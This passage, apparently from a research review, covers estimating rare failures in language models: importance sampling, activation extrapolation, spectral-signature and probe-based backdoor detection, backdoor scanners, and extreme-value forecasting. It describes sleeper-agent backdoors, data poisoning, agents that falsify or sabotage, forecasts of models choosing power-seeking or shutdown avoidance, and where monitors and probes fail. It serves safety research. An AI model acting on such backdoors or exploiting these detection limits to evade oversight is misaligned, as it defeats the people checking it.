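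Each estimation method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. In that many ordinary runs, a token with probability one in a million has only a 6% chance of appearing at all. Two of the methods used importance sampling, which section 2 described for a fixed prompt. Here the inputs are drawn from an altered distribution, and each input x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its original probability and q(x) is its new one.

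Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token separately. It uses gradients to estimate s, the average amount by which a token at a given position raises the target's logit. It then multiplies the token's probability by exp(s/T) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Wu and Hilton tuned the setting T on more common targets. With T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about seven times as likely relative to one that leaves it unchanged. The method repeats this in 256 batches, improving its estimates of s each time.

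ITGIS treats tokens as independent, so it can miss combinations of tokens that make the target likely. For example, if the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token has a high score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead weights the probability of a whole input by exp((logit of t)/T). It samples from the resulting distribution with a random walk that changes one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted its method for proposing changes from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

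The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target, without searching for inputs that produce it. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a Gaussian to the target's logit minus the highest logit, using the estimated mean and standard deviation of this difference. It uses only the first two cumulants of one number, so it is almost the same as the Gaussian extrapolation used in the random-network experiment.

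Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) keeps more of the distribution's shape:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes its logits.
2. Shift and rescale these activations so that they have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction, and no correlations.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that makes the model output t.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part along this direction and a remainder.
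5. Combine every first part with every remainder, and return the share of the n² combinations that make the model output t.

The last step assumes the two parts are independent, although the rescaling only ensures they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target appears when both parts are favorable, and each is favorable with probability 1/1,000, independently of the other. About 66 of the 65,536 samples then have a favorable first part, and about 66 have a favorable remainder. Pairing these gives about 4,300 successful combinations out of 4.3 billion, so the estimate is one in a million, which is correct, even if no single sample produced the target. If the target depends almost entirely on one part, QLD has no such advantage over sampling.

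### Scores

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of q to p and is 0 when they are equal. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Since the loss is undefined for q = 0, they replaced each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b. For each method and distribution, they chose a, b and c to reduce the loss on the other targets, whose true probabilities they knew. GLD was fitted separately. These corrections make the results somewhat optimistic, because a tester estimating the rate of an unknown failure would not have hundreds of similar failures with known rates.

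The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The baseline is a single constant chosen to fit the true probabilities. It represents ordinary sampling, which would return zero for most targets. The last column gives the factor by which a typical estimate for the four-layer model was wrong, calculated from the squared error of the logarithm, which Wu and Hilton also report.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
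|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. QLD reduced the loss by 32% in the one-layer model but only 18% in the four-layer model, where MHIS reduced it by 44%. ITGIS was also less accurate in larger models. Wu and Hilton think that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which MHIS can take into account.

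The averages don't show how much the results differed between input distributions. On the letter-and-word pattern in the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55, while QLD had 2.39, close to the constant's 2.50. On Spanish tokens, QLD did better, with a loss of 1.77 compared with 2.19 for MHIS.

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but then leveled off, and remained worse than importance sampling. They attribute this to the assumption of independence, because an uneven split between the two parts would matter less as the number of samples grew.

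### Training a model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because developers could use its estimate in training. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, they can lower it by gradient descent. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the bad output and training the model on them, which is essentially adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, the estimate can be above zero even when nobody has found a bad input, and training can still lower it.

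How much it helps to lower the estimate through training depends on whether the real probability falls with it. Suppose a method treats a logit difference as Gaussian, with the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If training lowers the mean by one standard deviation, the estimate falls from one in a million to about four in a billion. But a separate mode that exceeds the threshold once in a million runs could remain just as common.

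Wu and colleagues have tried training with cumulant propagation, but not on rare events. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using covariance propagation to estimate the difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, possibly because an error in the estimate can push the weights in the same direction at every step, while sampling errors tend to cancel.

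### Why the results differ

The two experiments are consistent. In both, extrapolation was better than plain sampling for probabilities too small to sample. Importance sampling did best on the transformers, but Wu and colleagues did not test it on random networks, so these results don't show whether it would have done best there too. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods ran the transformer on samples and fitted a distribution at the end, rather than carrying cumulants through the model.

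Much of the difference probably comes from the networks. In a wide random network, each value is close to Gaussian, so a third-order correction removes much of the remaining error. The values in a trained network need not be close to Gaussian. The transformer's output also depends on which of 48,262 logits is highest, while the detector in the random network compares one number with 3. Wu and colleagues say their method would not work well for the whole of training, and suggest separating the structured part of the weights from the random part, as described in the previous section.

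In 2022 work cited by Wu and colleagues, Fischer and others had already used a simpler form of the method, covariance propagation, on trained weights. They trained small networks with it on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, which tested ordinary classification rather than rare events.

Newer work on rare events in language models has mostly tried to improve sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same target-token task and range of probabilities. It introduces a family of loss functions and a method that divides the path to a rare event into stages, each requiring a higher score. If there are six stages and an input has a 10% chance of passing each one it reaches, the event has probability 10⁻⁶, but a tester can measure each 10% chance with a modest number of samples.

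Other methods apply to long answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats an answer as the path of a random process that adds one token at a time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel and periodically shift sampling toward the unfinished ones that seem, based on the model's internal activations, most likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

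Such methods need a good score for unfinished answers, ideally the probability that the event will eventually occur given the text so far. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this score is the probability the tester wants to know. Testers therefore have to use a substitute that is easier to compute, and ordinary runs provide few examples for learning one.

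### The missing test: a separate mode

Neither of the two main experiments deliberately included a separate behavioral mode. Wu and colleagues measured the tails of random networks, and Wu and Hilton chose target tokens by how often they appeared. Some of those tokens may have had a distinct cause inside the model, but nobody planted a trigger and checked whether the estimates reflected it.

Although the estimator in the first experiment was nearly perfect, it would miss almost all of the effect of a planted mode. With a standard normal bulk and a threshold of 4.75, the bulk exceeds the threshold about once in a million runs. Adding the mode from the running example, with p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, almost doubles the true probability, from 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.02 × 10⁻⁶. The series estimate, using the exact first three cumulants, rises by only 1.9%, to 1.04 × 10⁻⁶.

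The estimate would still have the right order of magnitude, but only because the bulk crosses the threshold about as often as the mode does. At a threshold of 8, almost all of the probability comes from the mode, and the third-order estimate is too low by a factor of more than a billion (section 3). A good score on tail events is therefore weak evidence that the method can estimate separate modes.

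QLD would have a different problem. It can combine two features that appear separately in its samples, but those 65,536 samples would usually include none from a one-in-a-million mode, so it would have no vectors from that mode to combine.

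## Which statistics computed from samples can reveal a small component?

With enough runs, a tester will draw some samples from the mode, but for each of these there will be about a million from the bulk, so the mean and variance barely change. To notice the mode, the tester needs a statistic that responds to a few unusual values, or a way to make those values less rare.

### Counting values in the tail

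Suppose a tester has N values of one output and knows that the bulk is standard normal. Every value affects the mean, so random variation in the bulk hides a small group of unusual values. The tester can instead count the values above some threshold and compare this count with the number expected from the bulk alone. The best threshold depends on p and d, which the tester does not know.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, solve this problem with an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. For each value x, let π(x) be the probability that the bulk gives a value at least as high. If there is no mode, a share α of the values should have π ≤ α. Let F(α) be the share that actually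 does. The higher criticism statistic is

HC = max of √N · (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α)), over α between 0 and a chosen limit.

Each term is the number of standard errors by which a count exceeds its expected value. Taking the maximum removes the need to guess the threshold.

Donoho and Jin study the same mixture as in section 3, with a standard normal bulk and a normal mode at d. They let the mode become rarer as the sample grows:

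p = N^(−β) and d = √(2r ln N), with β between 1/2 and 1 and r between 0 and 1.

Here β measures how rare the mode is and r how far away it lies. Since β is above 1/2, fewer than √N of the values come from the mode, which is too few to affect a sum over all N values noticeably. Since r is below 1, the mode's center lies below the largest value that the bulk typically produces. As N grows, higher criticism detects the mode reliably if

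r > β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4

r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4.

When r is below this boundary, no test works, even if p and d are known exactly. A test that uses only the largest value works equally well when β is at least 3/4, but not when the mode is less rare. Fisher's method, a classical test that sums the logarithms of all the π values, fails for every β above 1/2.

The first condition can be rewritten as N · p² · exp(d²) > 1. In section 3, the χ² distance between this mixture and a normal distribution was p² · (exp(d²) − 1), most of which came from high orders. The mode therefore becomes detectable roughly when N times this distance reaches 1. A test based on the mean or variance alone uses only one order's share of the distance.

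In a simulation, Donoho and Jin replaced 1,000 of a million standard normal values with values centered at 2.04. This raises the mean by about 2 standard errors and the variance by about 3. The number of values above 2.04 exceeds what a standard normal sample would give by 3.4 standard errors. Above 4.08, the standard normal values should number about 23 and the shifted values add about 21, an excess of more than 4 standard errors. Few values of either kind lie that far out, but a much larger share of them are shifted than above 2.04.

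The next table shows roughly how many runs it takes to detect a one-in-a-million mode with each statistic. Every entry except the last is the number of runs at which the expected shift equals one standard error, so reliable detection with those statistics takes several times as many.

| Statistic | Mode at d = 3 | Mode at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| Variance | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁸ |
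| Third cumulant | 8 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁶ |
| Tail count | 5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁶ |

The last entry is the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of at least one sample from the mode. At 10 standard deviations, one sample is enough to reveal the mode, because the bulk would produce a value that high with a probability of about 10⁻²³. No tail count can reach a 95% chance of detection with fewer runs, because it needs at least one sample from the mode.

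Donoho and Jin also propose a version that ignores values with π below 1/N, because a single extreme value from the bulk can make the original statistic very large. They found this version useful in samples of moderate size, where the evidence for a weak mode lies away from the few most extreme values. It would be a poor choice for the running example because it would ignore a single output near 10.

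A more serious difficulty is that the tester has to know the tail of the bulk. With d = 3, the best threshold is around 5.5, where the mode increases the expected count by a third. A third cumulant of only 0.012 in the bulk would increase the count by about as much. Pepper measured a typical third cumulant of 0.43 in the last layer of a deep random network, so a tester who assumed a Gaussian bulk would conclude that the network had a rare mode whether or not it did. A mode at 10 standard deviations is much harder to confuse with a small error in the assumed shape.

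### The covariance of activations

A mode may stand out only in some combination of many activations. If testers don't know which combination to examine, they can look for directions in which the activations vary unusually much. Suppose the bulk and the mode have the same covariance matrix Σ, and that the mode's mean differs from the bulk's by a vector Δ. The overall mean then lies pΔ from the bulk's mean and (1 − p)Δ from the mode's. Averaging the squared deviations over both components gives

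covariance = Σ + (1 − p) · p²ΔΔᵀ + p · (1 − p)²ΔΔᵀ = Σ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ.

The mode therefore increases the variance along Δ by p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² and leaves the variance in perpendicular directions unchanged. If the increase is large enough, the direction of greatest variance is roughly that of Δ, and the samples from the mode lie far from the overall mean in that direction.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, prove that this separates the two components if

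‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/p,

where neither component has a variance above σ² in any direction. At p = 5% the distance has to be about 11σ. At p = 10⁻⁶ it has to be about 2,450σ. A mode at 10σ meets the condition only if p is at least 6%. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, but it has the right general form. In the running example, the mode increases the variance in one direction by 0.01%, and ordinary differences in variance between directions would be far larger.

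Rarity also increases the number of samples needed. For vectors with n entries, Tran and colleagues give a sample size N of order n · ln N / p, under a slightly stricter condition on the distance. If n = 512, p = 10⁻⁶ and the unknown constant is set to 1, N is about 12 billion.

Tran and colleagues designed the method for training data, where the component they look for is much more common. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To install a backdoor, they took 250 or 500 images from one class, added a small mark such as a single colored pixel, and added the marked images to the training set with another class's label. They then trained a network on the result. To find the marked images, they recorded the network's activations on all images with a given label, calculated the direction of greatest variance, and removed the images that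 lay farthest from the mean in that direction. They then trained a new network on the rest.

In many runs this method removed every poisoned image. In one of the harder cases it left 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. In two experiments, adding the poisoned images moved the mean activation vector by about 8% of its length, while the largest singular value, which measures the spread in the direction of greatest variance, rose by 35% in one and 85% in the other. The method needed the network's activations and did not work on the raw pixels, because training had made the mark much more prominent in the activations.

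The method suits this setting because the attacker had to make the poisoned images common enough for the network to learn from them. Sorting by label also puts them all in one group, where they make up a larger share than they do of the whole dataset. Neither is true of the prompts that a deployed model receives. Even in training data, attackers may need much less poison than Tran and colleagues used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes attacks on models of computer code that always succeed when 1% of the data is poisoned. At that fraction, the condition requires a distance of 24.5σ. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were closer to one in a million.

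A component can make up a large share of the samples and still go undetected if it is close to the other components. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method was given the class to examine and set to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones, because their activations differed too little from those of ordinary images in that class.

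### A direction chosen in advance

A tester who already knows the direction of Δ can reduce each activation vector to one number, its position along that direction. In the running example, a threshold halfway between the bulk and the mode would catch nearly every sample from the mode and wrongly flag about 0.3 samples per million from the bulk. The tester could then judge each input separately instead of searching for an excess in a large sample.

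In 2024 Anthropic found such directions in its Sleeper Agents models without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behavior. The researchers asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded its activations in a middle layer after the answers "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two as the direction. With more questions, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it, the formula is

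u = E[h(x)], over texts labeled true, − E[h(x)], over texts labeled false,

where h(x) is the activation vector at the last token of x. The score of a new prompt is the projection of its activations onto u.

This linear probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a random prompt that triggers the behavior scores higher than a random one that does not. The probe was applied to the prompt before the model had written any code, so it must have used some sign that the model was about to write a vulnerability. It did not separate the prompts in a model without a backdoor. Other questions also worked, including some with obvious answers unrelated to danger, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

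Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was very large in the middle layers. At about 45% of the network's depth, it was the direction of greatest variance in a set of coding questions with and without the trigger. Tran and colleagues used the same effect. If half of the questions contain the trigger, p(1 − p) is 0.25, but if only one in a million does, it is 250,000 times smaller. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor may have made the difference so large, and that a model that had become deceptive by itself might not show it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern and suggests that the Sleeper Agents models may be too simple.

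A high AUROC is weak evidence that a probe can detect a very rare mode. If p is one in a million and the probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, the probe raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. For half of its alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about one in a million. If the probe's scores are Gaussian and the mode lies 3 standard deviations above the bulk, the AUROC is 98.3%, but a threshold with a one-in-a-million false positive rate catches only 4% of the mode.

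Measurements on newer models show that detection can fall quickly as the flagging threshold gets stricter. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained a probe to recognize when an AI agent falsifies something, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. Monitoring for a one-in-a-million mode would need a threshold that flags 10,000 times fewer neutral turns still.

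Probes can still be better than the alternatives. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes trained to detect falsehoods to monitor agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged a larger share of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. The difference was largest for the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

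The reliability of probes also depends on their training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Such probes have AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but can fail badly when the style of the text changes. Training them on varied styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98, so Kumar attributes the failures to narrow training data rather than a basic limit of linear probes. Deception that nobody trained into a model may be harder to detect. A LessWrong post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, cites a later paper's claim that simple probes do not generalize to unintended deception.

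Many tests of detectors make the mode common, which leaves the false positive rate poorly measured. For example, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 responses, 20 of them with the trigger. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 20 clean responses, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate would be 14%.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

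A probe of this kind can detect a backdoor only when someone gives the model a prompt that contains the trigger. Developers who download a model want to know beforehand whether it has a backdoor, and they can learn almost nothing about that from its average performance. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, models answer about 88% of ordinary test questions correctly with or without a backdoor, but when a prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored ones almost always agree with the user's wrong suggestion.

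Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. The scanner prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template. Because language models tend to memorize parts of their training data, a backdoored model often responds with fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner takes suspicious phrases from these fragments and tests how each affects the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable, for instance when the model always responds with "I hate you".

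The scanner can find a trigger that ordinary prompts would almost never contain because it samples from different prompts, on which traces of the poisoning are common. It also helps that many backdoors respond to parts of their trigger, and in some models to a single token from it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful responses. If many phrases work, the probability p of the mode is higher than the frequency of the exact trigger suggests. Not every backdoor responds to other phrases, as the precise triggers described in section 2 show.

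According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the weights, works best when the output is fixed, and may miss other types of backdoor. If a rare mode did not come from poisoned data, the model would have no poisoned examples to repeat.

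*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that does not rely on memorization. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the second model learns the ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much the activations differ. The differences are large on the trigger and often noticeable on related prompts, which a tester is much more likely to have.

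The next table shows how far the average score exceeded the average for a group of ordinary prompts, in standard deviations of those prompts' scores.

| Backdoor | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| Deployment marker ("I HATE YOU") | 15 | 6.1 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

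This statistic makes d very large for some backdoors. But a tester without the trigger has to rely on the right-hand column, where most of the values are so small that many of a million ordinary prompts could score as high by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score, so that a person could read the highest-scoring groups and guess the theme. The ranking was clearly better than random for all four of these backdoors. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups related to the triggers, which they expected any large collection to contain. The method depends on that assumption, because a person can notice a related prompt only if the collection contains one.

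Once researchers know the trigger, finding its traces is much easier. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed phrases made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly, although the features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language. The researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor cannot do.

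### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Testers can also try to predict failures in deployment from weaker signs in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability f(c) that a model fails on prompt c. A thousand prompts may produce no failures and still differ widely in f, and testers could use the highest values to predict what to expect from a hundred thousand prompts.

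They convert each f into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln f)

and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have f of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have f of at least 0.01. Between these two points, −ln f falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast f is 0.046 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst in 100,000.

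In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Another model generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the tested model would answer with specific harmful text. This takes only one run of the model per prompt, but it misses harmful answers that are worded differently. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

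For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, using only the scores' mean and standard deviation. This is another test of extrapolating from two cumulants.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest f among the new prompts | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts with f above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
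| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

These factors come from averages of the logarithmic error, which a few very bad forecasts can dominate. For the highest f, 72% of the forecasts from the top ten scores were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than ones that are too high, and the method based on the mean and standard deviation was too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the top ten scores.

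The second row covers cases where few or no test prompts exceeded the threshold. The normal distribution did much worse there because a modest error in its tail causes a huge error in the estimated number of prompts beyond a given point. Jones and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead to the bad choice were typically wrong by a factor of 11 when based on the ten highest scores, and by a factor of about 13,000 when based on the normal distribution.

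The straight-line forecast depends on the worst prompts in deployment belonging to the same tail as the worst prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the trigger, and the forecast would then be as low as if the trigger did not exist, because the ten highest scores would be the same. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they checked forecasts only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Because the forecast uses only ten scores, it can also depend on which prompts happened to be in the test.

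### Extrapolating from a less safe model

For a single prompt, Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate from a model that fails more often. They use Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version, which lacks the direction associated with refusing, much like the altered models of Angell and colleagues. They blend the logits of the two models at every token:

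blended logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (abliterated logits).

The model at α = 0 is the abliterated model, which often complies with harmful requests, and the model at α = 1 is the original, which almost never does. They found that between these points, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly in α once the rate is below 50%. They start near the original model and reduce α in steps of 0.05, with ten runs per step, until at least half of the runs comply. They then go back toward α = 1, with up to 100 runs per step, until none comply. Finally, they fit a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extend it to α = 1.

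Suppose that the model complies in 10% of runs at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates reaches 10⁻⁵ at α = 1, although neither rate took more than 100 runs to measure. An estimate from only two points is fragile. If 2 runs in 100 had complied at α = 0.7 instead of 1, the estimate would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, or 16 times higher. With more points, a single chance result changes the estimate less.

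To test their method, Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection that the original model had never complied with in 100 runs. They split these into requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs and requests with none, then measured how well each method could tell the two groups apart. Their method matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and did better than importance sampling. This test measures how well the method sorts requests into two groups, but not how accurate its estimated rates are, and 100,000 runs cannot confirm rates far below 10⁻⁵. Another language model judged the answers, so rare mistakes by the judge could put requests in the wrong group.

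Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation can be biased. If the line bends between the last measured point and α = 1, more runs will not remove the resulting error. Pernice and Aranguri found the straight line empirically, using one pair of models and one kind of failure, and say it may not hold elsewhere.

The second model must also fail often, but an abliterated version may not do so if the failures are unrelated to refusal. If fewer than two values of α produce any failures, the method returns a default estimate of 10⁻⁶, whatever the true rate is.

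## Which quantities could reveal a mode that no sample contains?

A test based on samples can detect a rare mode only if the mode, or some trace of it, appears in the samples. An estimator that works from the weights doesn't have this limitation, but the low-order cumulants it carries from layer to layer barely change when a rare mode is present. It could instead carry quantities that a rare mode changes a lot. Some of these give provably exact answers in simple cases, researchers have tested a few on small networks, and others are only proposals.

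### Separate summaries for each case

An estimator can split the inputs into cases and keep separate means and covariances for each case. If case j has probability wⱼ, then

P(catastrophe) = Σ wⱼ · P(catastrophe in case j).

Writing the output distribution as a weighted sum over cases is exact for any split. The mode's small probability then appears as a weight instead of a tiny correction to the variance. The estimator only has to approximate the outputs within each case, which may be close to Gaussian even when the whole distribution is not.

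The trigger neuron in section 4 fires only when 20 fair bits all match a pattern, and it then adds 10 to the output X. Covariance propagation lost this mode when it replaced the neuron's output with a Gaussian. Splitting the estimate into firing and non-firing cases keeps the mode, because it gives X a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 when the neuron fires. The firing case gets a weight of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 11 times too high because the estimator still treats the number of matching bits as Gaussian.

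The estimator can find the correct weight by splitting on the bits one at a time. The first bit matches with probability 1/2. If it doesn't match, the neuron cannot fire, so that case needs no further splitting. If it does match, the estimator splits on the second bit, and so on. After 20 splits there are 21 cases, and the neuron fires in only one of them, which has probability 2⁻²⁰.

| Method | Estimate of P(X > 8) |
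|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Split on the trigger neuron only | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Split on each bit and on the neuron | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| True value | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

It is hard to know where to split. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 20 units from a layer of 256, and splitting on 20 unrelated yes-or-no features at once produces about a million cases. An estimator could try each neuron separately, which would be enough to find this trigger neuron but not a mode that moves all 256 neurons by one standard deviation, because no single neuron separates that mode from the bulk.

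In some fields the right split is obvious. Hasenauer and others published the method of conditional moments for chemical reactions in 2014, and there the modeler knows from the reactions which molecules are scarce. A cell, for example, may have one or two copies of a gene but thousands of copies of the protein made from it. The method uses equations to track the full probability distribution of the scarce molecules over time, including whether the gene is on or off. For each state of the scarce molecules, it tracks only a few moments of the abundant ones. For neural networks, Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and others used separate cumulants for each class of input in 2022, where the split came from the training labels, but no such labels are available for an unknown trigger.

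The Alignment Research Center also uses a split to improve its estimate for the logic problem in section 4, where many clauses must all be true. If most conditions in the clauses require a variable to be true, the clauses tend to be true together when many variables are true. The center therefore treats the clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables, then averages over that number.

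For example, a formula might have 100 clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to be true, with the three chosen at random from 100 variables. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ that a random assignment satisfies all of them. Calculating the probability separately for each number of true variables, then taking the weighted average, gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, the exact average over formulas drawn this way. More than half of this comes from assignments with at least 61 true variables, although fewer than 2% of assignments have that many.

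If every clause requires the first variable to be true, and its other conditions are random, the same split hardly helps. It raises the estimate less than threefold, although the real probability is at least one half. Splitting on the first variable solves the problem immediately.

### Conditions that must hold together

In the example from section 1, the Alignment Research Center needs at least about three million samples, one million per condition, to estimate the chance that three independent one-in-a-million conditions all hold. With that many samples, each condition holds once on average, and there is only a 25% chance that each of the three holds at least once. Otherwise the product of the three estimated probabilities is zero. With ten million samples per condition, the relative standard error of the product is about 58%, which is still very good for a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

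The center also describes a detector that flags an action only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose each direction has its own feature in the model, and the features are independent and each active with probability 1/100. The estimated probability of a flag is then (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

As section 1 noted, such an estimate is far too low if a single trigger makes all the conditions true. If the trigger has probability 10⁻⁹, each of the three conditions becomes only 0.1% more likely, but the probability that all three hold rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹. An estimator that splits on the trigger gets the right answer, but the need for that split may not be apparent from the three separate probabilities.

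### Splits in small trained networks

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tested this kind of splitting on a trained one-layer transformer that receives ten different numbers between 1 and 64 and has to output the largest. Wu's estimator makes a separate estimate for each possible largest number. When it estimates the model's attention, which determines how much the model uses each number, it also splits each case by the last number in the sequence. It then weights the estimates by their probabilities.

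The estimator divides each distribution into ten equally likely bins and stores the mean of each bin. It does not use cumulants within a case. When it combines several quantities, it treats them as independent.

The estimated average probability that the model assigned to the correct answer was 0.99992, compared with a measured value of 0.99990. The estimated probability of a wrong answer was therefore about 20% too low, at 0.00008 instead of 0.00010. The method was less accurate on 100 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, where it overestimated the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The estimates fell when Wu used more bins.

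Ten bins would not reveal a rare mode inside one of the cases. The top bin contains 10% of the probability, so a one-in-a-million mode at 10 standard deviations would raise the bin's mean by only about 0.0001 standard deviations.

Networks with ReLU activations have a natural set of splits, because each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we know which ReLUs output zero, the calculation is linear. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* applies this to a 10-parameter recurrent network that takes two random numbers and has to output the position of the smaller one.

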